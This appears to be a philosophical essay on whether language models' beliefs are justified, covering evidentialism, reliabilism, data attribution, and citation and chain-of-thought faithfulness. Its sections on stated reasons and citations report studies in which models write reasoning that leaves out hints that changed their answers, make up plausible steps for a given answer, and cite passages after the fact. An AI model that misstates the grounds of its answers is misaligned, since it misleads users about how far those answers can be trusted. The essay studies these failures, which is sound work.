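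Whether a sentence is grammatical English depends largely on how English speakers talk, so people get their feel for grammar from the facts it is about. But which city is the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what people write, so a model's disposition to answer "Ulaanbaatar" is direct evidence of what people write. It is evidence about Mongolia only to the extent that they write the truth about it, which they nearly always do for capital cities.

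Not every disposition to say something can count as evidence, as the example of the village organist's birthday shows. Suppose the network retained nothing from the obituary and spreads its probability thinly over the calendar, so that it is slightly disposed to give each date. These slight dispositions support none of the dates. If the software happens to draw 14 March, the network may then become strongly disposed to repeat that date, but only because the date is now in the text. Counting this as evidence would be the mistake that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the two boxes. Cappelen and Dever's proposal works here if it covers only dispositions that were strong before the network answered. The invented date then has no support, while a date retained from the obituary has some.

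The knuckle-cracking answer is harder to judge, because GPT-3 was strongly disposed to say that the habit may cause arthritis, just as a model is disposed to say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. If a strong disposition is enough for justification, both beliefs are justified, though one is false. That may be right for a model whose training text contained only the myth, as it would be for a person who had heard nothing else. But suppose a model that repeats the myth also answers, when asked what medical studies have found, that they found no link. It then has further evidence that doesn't support the myth, so its belief fails Feldman and Conee's second condition. Researchers could test for this by asking a model about the same claim in several ways.

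Feldman and Conee would probably require more than a disposition to justify even the belief about Ulaanbaatar. They discuss Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant who finds himself believing that the president is in New York. His clairvoyance is real, but he has no evidence that he has it, so Feldman and Conee deny that his belief is well-founded. They say ordinary sight is different because it involves conscious experiences and because people have plenty of other evidence that their eyes can be trusted. A model may have no experiences, but it could have evidence that it is reliable, such as a record in its prompt of how often its earlier answers were right. Without such evidence, their view seems to imply that nearly everything a model answers from its weights is ill-founded. It also casts doubt on whether beliefs about tigers are well-founded, unless a mere feeling of sureness counts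 as evidence for people. If it does, it is unclear why a strong disposition shouldn't count for a model.

### Tracing answers to training text

If "Ulaanbaatar" rests on training text, it should be possible to find out which text. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the network again and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

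influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the answer. The gradient *g*(*z*) gives, for each weight, how the loss on *z* would change if that weight changed slightly, and *g*(*q*) is the same for the answer. *H* describes how the training loss curves as the weights change, and researchers have to approximate it. Roughly, an example has a high score if the changes that made the network better at predicting it also made the answer more likely.

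Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these scores by retraining. They trained one small model on a body of text and another on the same text without any of the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact, they knew it had come from those sentences. The examples with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always state the fact. They also cite a study of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

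When a data attribution method doesn't trace a model's answers to texts that support them, there is reason to suspect the method before concluding that the model didn't rely on such texts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as what a made-up function returns, so that only documents they had written could be the source. The attribution method TRAK found about 90 per cent of the sources when one document taught each fact, but less than 10 per cent when 50 did. Simple keyword search still worked well.

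Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to a token in a training document, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of a loss based on the odds

When *p* is 0.99, the first factor is 0.01. A token the network has learned to predict confidently therefore hardly counts, even if it is the token that states the fact. Switching to the second loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

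Repetition also makes it less clear what the right answer would be. Removing any one atlas from the training data would not change the answer "Ulaanbaatar", because thousands of other texts give the same name. The atlas may still contribute, just as each leg of a five-legged table helps hold it up even if the table would stand after losing any one of them. It makes more sense to test what happens when all the texts are removed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite retraining studies in which removing or anonymising mentions of the people and places involved suppressed learning of the facts. So it is reasonable to say that "Ulaanbaatar" rests on the texts that state it, taken together. But models also recalled some facts when no matching text linked the people and places involved, apparently by inferring them from related facts or from how common certain answers were.

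Tracing an answer to its causes doesn't show that those causes were good evidence, since the knuckle-cracking answer has thousands of sources too. Finding the answer's words in the training data doesn't show this either. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in a few seconds. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open training documents containing those words and follow a link to the original page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

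### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

We can also find out what a network's belief is based on by asking it. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, and it cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. They consider this a substantial justification for the belief.

A model may give a good justification for a belief that it actually holds for some other reason. In an example from Keith Lehrer, a lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a reading of tarot-like cards. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He can recite the argument and see that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer believes only because of the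 cards. If Goldman is right, a model that recites an excellent argument may also lack knowledge if its belief doesn't depend on that argument.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that this reasoning is faithful when information passes from the prompt to the answer only through the written steps. The steps must be necessary, meaning that the answer would be worse without them. This is close to McCain's test for basing.

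In one common experiment, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In earlier work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) or to agreement with the user (53.9 per cent). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so people who read only the answer would seldom learn what had influenced it. These rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage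 points.

It may be sensible for a model to rely on a hint, such as a mention in the question that an expert favours one option. But if the model then presents a different argument for its answer, it misleads readers about how well supported the answer is. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a clear case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model made up a plausible chain of steps to support an answer it had been given. Researchers could see this in the network's activity but not in the text.

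Written reasoning matters more when questions are hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and made them answer. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the network's activity. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, they could often tell the answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent with similar accuracy. On harder science questions the reduction was only 30 per cent, and the answer emerged gradually during the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well.

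A model's answer to a recall question probably doesn't rest on the reasoning written before it. The answer can still be justified, because it may rest on what the network learned in training. People who know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia would also have to make up an argument for it if someone insisted on one. For a hard problem, the written steps are a much better guide to the model's grounds.

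Even a correct explanation may have little to do with what a model does. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models adjust compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and the settings used to train neural networks. Successful actions were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations when the model could observe little of what determined the results, but 30 points less common when it could observe a lot. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both cases. Chacón Sartori concludes that we should judge models partly by whether their explanations and actions are properly connected, which is a version of the basing requirement.

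### What a citation adds

A model with search tools can read a page and cite it, but the citation shows what the answer rests on only if the page supports the answer and also helped to cause it. Most evaluations check only the first condition. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if it meets the first condition and faithful if it meets both. Suppose a model with two documents answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. It may have read this in the first document and cited it. Or it may have answered from its weights and then looked for a document that agreed, in which case the citation is correct but unfaithful. It might even cite the second document, which only says that Berlin has great nightlife, and then the citation is incorrect. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

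Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, in three steps:

1. Give the model five passages and a question, and have it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer.
2. Copy four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model didn't cite for it.
3. Ask the question again and see whether the citation moves.

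In one case the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on questions based on other web pages. With no words added, the rate was zero. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' rates were about the same, though one was slightly worse.

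The citations that didn't move may still be unfaithful. A model could answer from memory and then find the right passage to cite by its meaning, and this test wouldn't detect it.

An unfaithful citation can be just as useful as a faithful one to a reader who opens the cited page. If the article supports the claim, the reader has good evidence for it, however the network produced the answer. Faithfulness matters more when nobody checks, because a citation that would have appeared anyway is a poor sign that the answer is right. It also matters for whether the model's own belief is justified. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that retrieval and tools make a language model "more convincing rather than more knowing". That goes too far for an agent that would have named Anne Hidalgo as mayor of Paris and names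 her successor only because it read a news report, since its answer depends on a report that supports it.

### Tools that generate text

Not everything a tool returns is evidence, however. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that consults a "risk expert" tool, which is really another language model. The tool returns "High risk", and the software adds this to the agent's text just as it would a database result. A guess is then treated as an observation merely because it came through a tool, which Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering.

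Romanchuk and Bondar define a proposition's warrant, or epistemic support, as the observations behind it together with the rules of inference that lead from them to it. A step adds warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule whose correctness someone has established independently. They therefore sort tools into observers, computations, and generators. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting a list, transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new propositions, and they say this output should never count as an observation. If the software ignores these differences, they argue, a model's claims can end up supporting themselves, and a better model won't fix this.

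They are right that a tool's interface adds no support of its own. But their rule would also rule out much good testimony. A doctor who gives a second opinion generates a proposition, and it can be good evidence if the doctor doesn't simply repeat the first doctor's mistakes. Suppose an agent's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, and a second model approves 95 per cent of right answers. If it also approves 80 per cent of wrong ones, perhaps because it learned from the same data, its approval raises the chance only to

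(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73

If it approves only 10 per cent of wrong ones, the chance rises to about 0.96. A second model's approval can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, and telling which requires a record of that model's past verdicts.

Web search doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. An agent that searches observes what a page contains, but the page itself is testimony, possibly from a language model. An agent that finds the organist's birthday on a site that copied it from a chatbot has observed the text but learned nothing about when she was born.

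### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, a model can support a claim with grounds that nobody has to take on trust. It can write a proof in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit. A small program then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

A reader can accept a proof that Lean has checked without knowing how the model found it or whether the model described its reasoning faithfully. The reader still has to trust the checking program, and someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the theorem is supposed to say and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and people can inspect them without relying on the model. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, Lean applies rules whose correctness others have established, so a successful check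 adds warrant even though a model generated the proof.

The proof supports the theorem for anyone who has it, but a particular model's belief in the theorem may rest on something else. An agent that wrote the proof, checked it in Lean and read that the check had succeeded has excellent grounds for believing the theorem. A later model that learned the result from news reports would rely on testimony, like most people who believe it.

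Lean can't do the same for the organist's birthday, because no rule of logic determines when she was born. At best, a model can link to the obituary so the user can read the date there.

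## Reliability as the test of justification

When a model answers from its weights, with no citation and no proof, it is hard to say what evidence it has. Evidentialists have to settle this before they can say whether its belief is justified. Process reliabilists don't, because they ask only how often the process that produced the belief leads to the truth. ("Belief" still means at least a quasi-belief when it applies to a model.)

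### Goldman's theory

Goldman built his theory from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to give people unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning tend to give them justified ones. He noticed that guesswork and the like often lead to error, while perception and the like mostly lead to truth, and he proposed that justification depends on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out his two main principles, which are roughly:

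1. If a reliable process produces a belief without starting from other beliefs, the belief is justified.
2. If a process does start from other beliefs, the new belief is justified when those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads to truths when it starts from truths.

Both principles apply only if the believer has no evidence that should make them give up the belief, which is why Jones isn't justified in trusting his memories after hearing his parents' story about amnesia. Goldman didn't say exactly what share of a process's beliefs must be true for the process to count as reliable. The share must be well above half but can be less than 100 per cent, so a justified belief can be false.

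These principles don't require the believer to give reasons. In an example from Richard Feldman, an expert and a novice birdwatcher see a pink-spotted flycatcher, and both believe that it is one. The expert matches features of the bird to stored memories, while the novice jumps to the conclusion out of excitement. The expert's belief is justified even if the expert can't say which features settled it. A model that outputs "Ulaanbaatar" after training on thousands of consistent texts is like the expert, and a model that makes up a birthday for the village organist is like the novice.

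Goldman's reliabilism also allows a belief to be justified by its history, if it came from a reliable process, even one that finished long ago. It therefore doesn't matter that a model no longer has the atlases it was trained on. Researchers can estimate reliability by grading a model's answers, without first deciding what counts as evidence for a neural network. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) considers it an advantage that reliabilism explains justification in terms such as truth and causation, whereas evidentialists still have to explain what it is to have evidence and what it is for evidence to support something.

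### Paul's instrumental beliefs

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied this approach to language models in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. She holds that a model can gain instrumental beliefs by using next-word generation as an instrument, and that such a belief is justified if the model's use of the instrument is reliable. She adds that next-word generation is reliable only in some contexts.

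On this account, a model's beliefs can be justified even though it works by predicting tokens. Prediction is the process being assessed, and whether it justifies a belief depends on how often it leads to true ones. The answers about Ulaanbaatar and the organist both come from predicting the next word, but prediction is reliable in only one of those contexts.

Paul had earlier argued with Ilker Yildirim that models have "instrumental knowledge", and that their appropriate outputs are evidence that they infer the structure of a task. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. Showing that a model is reliable doesn't answer that objection. A good thermometer is extremely reliable, but in a comparison Beddor attributes to Feldman, it "knows" the temperature only metaphorically. Paul's account explains when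 a model's beliefs are justified if it has any, but we need a separate argument that it has some.

Her caveat about contexts is also incomplete, because the context an answer belongs to must be specified before anyone can judge whether the process was reliable there.

### One answer, many processes

Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday and comes to believe there is a maple tree near her house. The process that produced her belief was perception, but also vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday afternoon and, in Beddor's version, forming a belief about a maple tree while wearing clean Converse shoes. Each of these types of process has its own success rate, and the theory has no rule for choosing which one to use.

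With a model, the choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model gives a date for the organist's birthday. The figures in this table are invented:

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 92% |
| Answering questions about birthdays | 60% |
| Answering questions about the birthdays of people mentioned once in the training data | 20% |
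| Producing a date when the network has retained none | 0.3% |

The belief is justified if we describe the process as answering factual questions, but not if we describe it as answering questions about people mentioned once, even though the answer and the calculation are the same. Earl Conee and Feldman, who pressed this problem hardest, demand a way of choosing the description that isn't arbitrary, fits our judgments about which beliefs are justified, and stays true to the spirit of reliabilism, and they doubt that there is one.

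One reply is to use the description that people would ordinarily give of a belief-forming process. When people name an object, they nearly always pick a middle level of description, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "Labrador". In one study, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses used the same word. Erik Olsson suggests that people converge on descriptions of belief-forming processes in a similar way. To test this, Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had done it. The viewers mostly used the same verb, and in a follow-up, estimates of a process's reliability correlated with judgments of whether the belief was justified.

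This works less well for language models, because people watching one see only a question and an answer. They would naturally say the model "answered", whether it had retained the date or invented it. "Remembered" and "guessed" would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can tell which applies without knowing what happened inside the network.

James Beebe's proposal is more useful here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the information-processing procedure that the believer used and looks for the broadest class of cases that can't be divided further in a way that affects the success rate. "Answering factual questions" fails this test, since success depends on how often the training data mention the fact. "People mentioned once" fails too. Suppose the network retained the date for 20 per cent of these people and gets those right 99 per cent of the time, while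 it makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is then

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 1/365 ≈ 0.20

The 20 per cent figure therefore describes neither process. Retained dates are correct 99 per cent of the time and invented ones about 0.3 per cent, so under Beebe's rule only the belief in a retained date is justified, which seems right.

Critics worry that more than one class may always meet Beebe's standard. Even invented dates can be divided further, since a guess of 29 February is right less often than a guess of 14 March. But this division makes no difference, because both rates are far too low for justification. Researchers can also look inside networks, unlike Smith, for internal states that mark the divisions. The "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues found are a rough example, although a model can recognise a name without having stored that person's birthday.

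Juan Comesaña replies instead that everyone has this problem. Evidentialists need an account of what it is to base a belief on evidence, and he argues that any such account also has to choose between descriptions of a process. So nobody can avoid the problem by giving up reliabilism, though his reply doesn't solve it.

### Reliable without knowing it

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has a perfect record but no evidence of it. Keith Lehrer's Truetemp is a closer parallel to a language model, because his ability is engineered. A surgeon secretly implants a device in his brain that measures the temperature accurately and produces matching thoughts. He later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. BonJour and Lehrer conclude that beliefs like these are unjustified, and that reliability is therefore not enough for justification. If they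 are right, a model's reliable beliefs are also unjustified when it has no information about its own record.

Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against being clairvoyant. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed signs of it by now, such as strange hunches that turned out to be true. Beddor supports this reply with the case of a clairvoyant baby, who has had no time to notice whether such signs are missing. The baby believes his father is in the kitchen, and Beddor is inclined to think this belief is justified.

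Models are often better placed than the adult Norman to judge their own reliability. Recent training data contain a lot of writing about language models, including reports that they answer common factual questions well and invent details about obscure people. This evidence supports a model's answer about Mongolia and counts against its answer about the organist. A model trained only on text from before language models existed would lack this evidence, so it would be more like the baby.

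Goldman's reply depends on an account of when evidence defeats a belief. On his own account, a belief is defeated if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. Beddor argues that this fails when a second source corrects the first. Suppose an agent believes on good grounds that a museum is open, then reads on a usually accurate site that it has closed, and then reads an official notice that the site confused it with another museum. Trusting the site is still a reliable process that the agent could use, so Goldman's account implies that the original belief is still defeated, even though the notice has restored its support. Reliabilists seem to need something like the evidentialist's idea of weighing all the evidence to handle such cases, and Beddor recommends combining reliabilism and evidentialism.

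Jack Lyons thinks the problem with Norman and Truetemp is where their abilities came from. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", which develops through learning together with innate constraints and whose workings the believer can't observe. Truetemp's device is neither innate nor learned. A network learns to name capitals, and its design could serve as the innate constraints, so a model might meet Lyons's requirement even though Truetemp doesn't. A single fact that researchers write directly into the weights would be more like Truetemp's device. Beddor doubts that origin matters so much. He imagines an alien born without the clairvoyance normal for her species, who acquires it from radioactive waste an hour after birth, and he thinks her beliefs are as justified as her cousins'.

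Another version of reliabilism, "approved-list reliabilism", helps to explain why people disagree about whether a model's beliefs are justified. It holds that people use experience to sort processes into lists of reliable and unreliable ones, then call a belief justified if the process behind it resembles one on the reliable list. Most people reject clairvoyance because it resembles processes on their unreliable list. Someone who thinks of a language model as autocomplete will probably compare it to guessing, while someone who uses one every day may compare it to looking things up. The theory describes how people judge justification, so we can't use it to decide which of these two people has the better list.

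Checking a model's answers only against the model itself can't make up for missing evidence about its reliability. In a puzzle about reliabilism, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Comparing a model's answers with its own memory repeats her mistake. Some philosophers say the mistake is using a method that could never have counted against the gauge. Sampling a model's answer many times is slightly better, because the answers could disagree. But if the network learned a popular misconception, the answers will all agree, and only a separate source could expose the error.

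### The deceived believer

The opposite objection is that a belief can be justified even when the process that produced it is unreliable. Beddor's example is Renée, whose life seems ordinary but whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Her perception almost always gives her false beliefs. When she seems to see a tree, there is no tree, yet most people judge that she is justified in believing there is one.

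Suppose two networks have the same design and training method, but one learns from ordinary text and the other from a library in which forgers have consistently changed the capital of every country. Both learn equally well, but nearly all of the second network's answers about capitals are false. According to simple reliabilism, the first network's beliefs about capitals are justified and the second's are not. Researchers have created milder versions of this case by training models on invented documents.

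Some reliabilists accept this verdict and say that the deceived believer is blameless but not justified. Similarly, a driver doing 61 miles an hour has broken a 60-mile limit, but has an excuse if the speedometer shows 59. Beddor answers that Renée seems to be believing what she ought to, and not just breaking a rule with an excuse, since she shouldn't believe that there is no tree and it would be odd for her to suspend judgment. The same goes for the second network, which couldn't make sense of its texts by denying what they all state.

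Lyons holds that the beliefs Renée infers aren't justified but still have something in their favour, because her inferences are conditionally reliable, meaning that they would lead to truths if they started from truths. One could extend this to the deceived network by treating its training texts as the starting point, though texts aren't beliefs and Lyons's account wasn't meant for them. The network would then get credit for learning well from its sources. But conditional reliability is easy to achieve, as Beddor shows with Ken, who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art. Ken's inference that both are true is perfectly conditionally reliable, even though both beliefs are absurd.

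Other reliabilists keep the intuition about Renée by measuring reliability in a different world. One option is to use the world of whoever is making the judgment. Perception is reliable in our world, and learning from text is fairly reliable with our libraries, so we can call both Renée and the second network justified. Awkwardly, the demon could then truly say that our beliefs are unjustified, because it would be judging by the standards of its own world.

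Another option is to measure reliability in the conditions where a process can perform its function. If human vision exists because it helped our ancestors represent their surroundings accurately, then Renée's vision is reliable in those conditions, and her beliefs are justified. But if Renée's ancestors also lived under the demon, their vision never represented their surroundings accurately, and it is hard to say that doing so is its function.

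This reply usefully distinguishes between deceived models. Suppose developers train a model on ordinary text, reward it for accuracy, and only later train it on forged documents. If the earlier training gave it the function of tracking truth, it resembles a Renée who has moved to the demon's world, and its new beliefs may be justified. A network trained only on the forgers' library resembles the Renée whose ancestors were always deceived. The reply therefore depends on whether training can give any model such a function, a point on which Cappelen and Dever disagree with the sceptics.

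In practice, it helps to measure how well a model learns from the text it receives separately from how often its answers are true. The deceived network learns well, but its answers are often false. Even though its developers should blame the library for those errors, its users shouldn't believe its answers about capitals.

### Whether the answer would change with the facts

Reliability in Goldman's sense is an average over many beliefs. Some philosophers require more for knowledge, and they disagree about how much. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge to language models and surveys about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on them. The definitions treat knowledge as true belief, justified true belief, a state that can't be broken down into parts, belief that arises from intellectual virtue, or predictive accuracy. The choice of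 definition affects what a model counts as knowing. Under the first, a model that guessed the organist's birthday correctly and went on to rely on it would know the date.

To rule out such luck, some philosophers require a belief to track the facts. They have two main ways of spelling this out:

- A belief is sensitive if the believer, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false.
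- A belief is safe if it is true in all the most similar situations in which the believer holds it by the same method.

Suppose someone looks out the window and believes there is a dog outside. The belief is sensitive if they wouldn't have held it had there been no dog. It is safe if, in very similar situations, they hold it only when there is a dog. Either condition implies that the belief is true, so a false belief can't be sensitive or safe, though it can be justified.

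A model's belief that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia can be safe without being sensitive. If Mongolia moved its capital tomorrow, a model without a search tool would still answer "Ulaanbaatar", so its belief isn't sensitive to that change. But countries rarely move their capitals, so the answer is true in most similar situations, and the belief seems safe. Whether the belief is sensitive also depends on which change we imagine. If another city had been the capital for the past century, the model would have learned that from its training texts, so its belief is sensitive to that change.

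Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes two ways a model's answers can depend on the facts. A model can inherit the effects of corrections people made before training, such as fixing an error in an atlas. But after training, a new fact can affect the answer only through a live source, such as a search, a sensor, a test result or a person's correction. Reynolds applies this even to models trained against a checker. The checker corrected the model's arithmetic during training, but the finished model still can't check today's sales figure from its weights alone.

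A live source isn't enough either. Reynolds says it can correct an error only if the relevant change reaches the system and the system can register the mismatch. The check must not repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. The mismatch must also be specific enough to act on, and the system must be able to improve its output in response. If a thermometer's drift monitor raises correct alerts that everyone ignores, only the last condition fails, but the readings stay wrong.

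Phukan and colleagues came close to testing sensitivity when they checked whether search agents' answers kept up with people leaving office or dying. A more controlled test would use facts that researchers can alter themselves:

1. Give an agent a working program and ask whether it passes a set of tests.
2. In a fresh session, break the program without saying so, and ask again.
3. Repeat this with many programs, and record how often the agent reports a pass for a broken program and a failure for a working one.

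Researchers need both error rates, because an agent that always reported failure would never wrongly report a pass. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge also requires that the person would believe the proposition if it were true. Reynolds similarly wants researchers to count harmful changes to correct answers as well as successful repairs. Swapping the page that a search tool returns would be an easier experiment, but it would test sensitivity to the page rather than to the fact, because an agent that follows a forged page changes its answer when the fact hasn't changed.

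To test safety, researchers would vary details that could easily have been different, such as the wording of the question or the random draw of tokens, and check whether the same method still gives a true answer. They would have to count all the method's answers, including those that differ from the original. Suppose a model guesses 14 March for the organist's birthday and happens to be right. Her birthday is fixed, so the date is correct in every similar situation in which the model gives it, and a strict reading of the definition counts the lucky guess as safe. But a slightly different draw would have produced 2 June or 9 October, and those errors show that the method is unreliable. For "Ulaanbaatar", nearly every draw would give the same city, or another spelling of its name.

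### The model's justification and the user's

A user who believes a model's output has a belief that needs its own justification. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models increasingly meet the reliabilist's standard but fail a stricter one, on which a person has reflective knowledge only if they grasp the reasons their belief is true. Someone who has followed a proof of Pythagoras's theorem has this kind of knowledge, unlike someone who merely trusts the textbook. Hila thinks models reliably pass on truths whose grounds people have already established, without grasping those grounds themselves.

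The claim that models only pass on truths other people have established no longer fits the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's answers to Chandra and colleagues' unpublished physics problems exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions, so nobody had established those answers before the model gave them. Hila could still deny that the model understood its reasoning, but that denial now depends on a view about what understanding is, since the model produced the results itself.

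Hila is mainly concerned about users. If people accept reliable answers instead of working things out, fewer of them will understand why the answers are right, and societies depend on some people being able to check them. Hila therefore proposes norms for individuals and institutions, and possibly legal limits. But Hila doesn't expect everyone to follow every proof. Someone who lacks the reasons for a claim can assess how reliable its source is.

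For a reliabilist, how justified the user is depends partly on which answers the user accepts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone asks a model 80 questions about well-known facts, which it gets right 98 per cent of the time, and 20 about obscure birthdays, which it gets right 20 per cent of the time. If they believe every answer, the share of their new beliefs that are true is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.82

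If they believe only the answers about well-known facts, it is 0.98. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the user's judgment. The generality problem applies here too, because a user who relies on the model's overall record for an answer about the organist is using the wrong record.

Either the model or its user can be justified in believing an answer when the other isn't. A model may have an excellent process for naming capitals, while a user who has never used a chatbot before accepts its answer because the interface looks professional. Evidentialists would call this user's belief unjustified, and a reliabilist might agree, since trusting things that look professional often leads to error. Conversely, a user may have a long record of a model's checked answers that the model can't access. The user then has the evidence that Norman lacked, and can be justified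 in believing the answer even if BonJour is right that the model isn't.

Linda Zagzebski questions whether reliability adds anything to a true belief. She points out that a good espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a lucky guess at the organist's birthday works as well for a birthday card as the date from the obituary. But people can taste the coffee, whereas a user who has to ask for the birthday can't tell whether the date is right by reading it.
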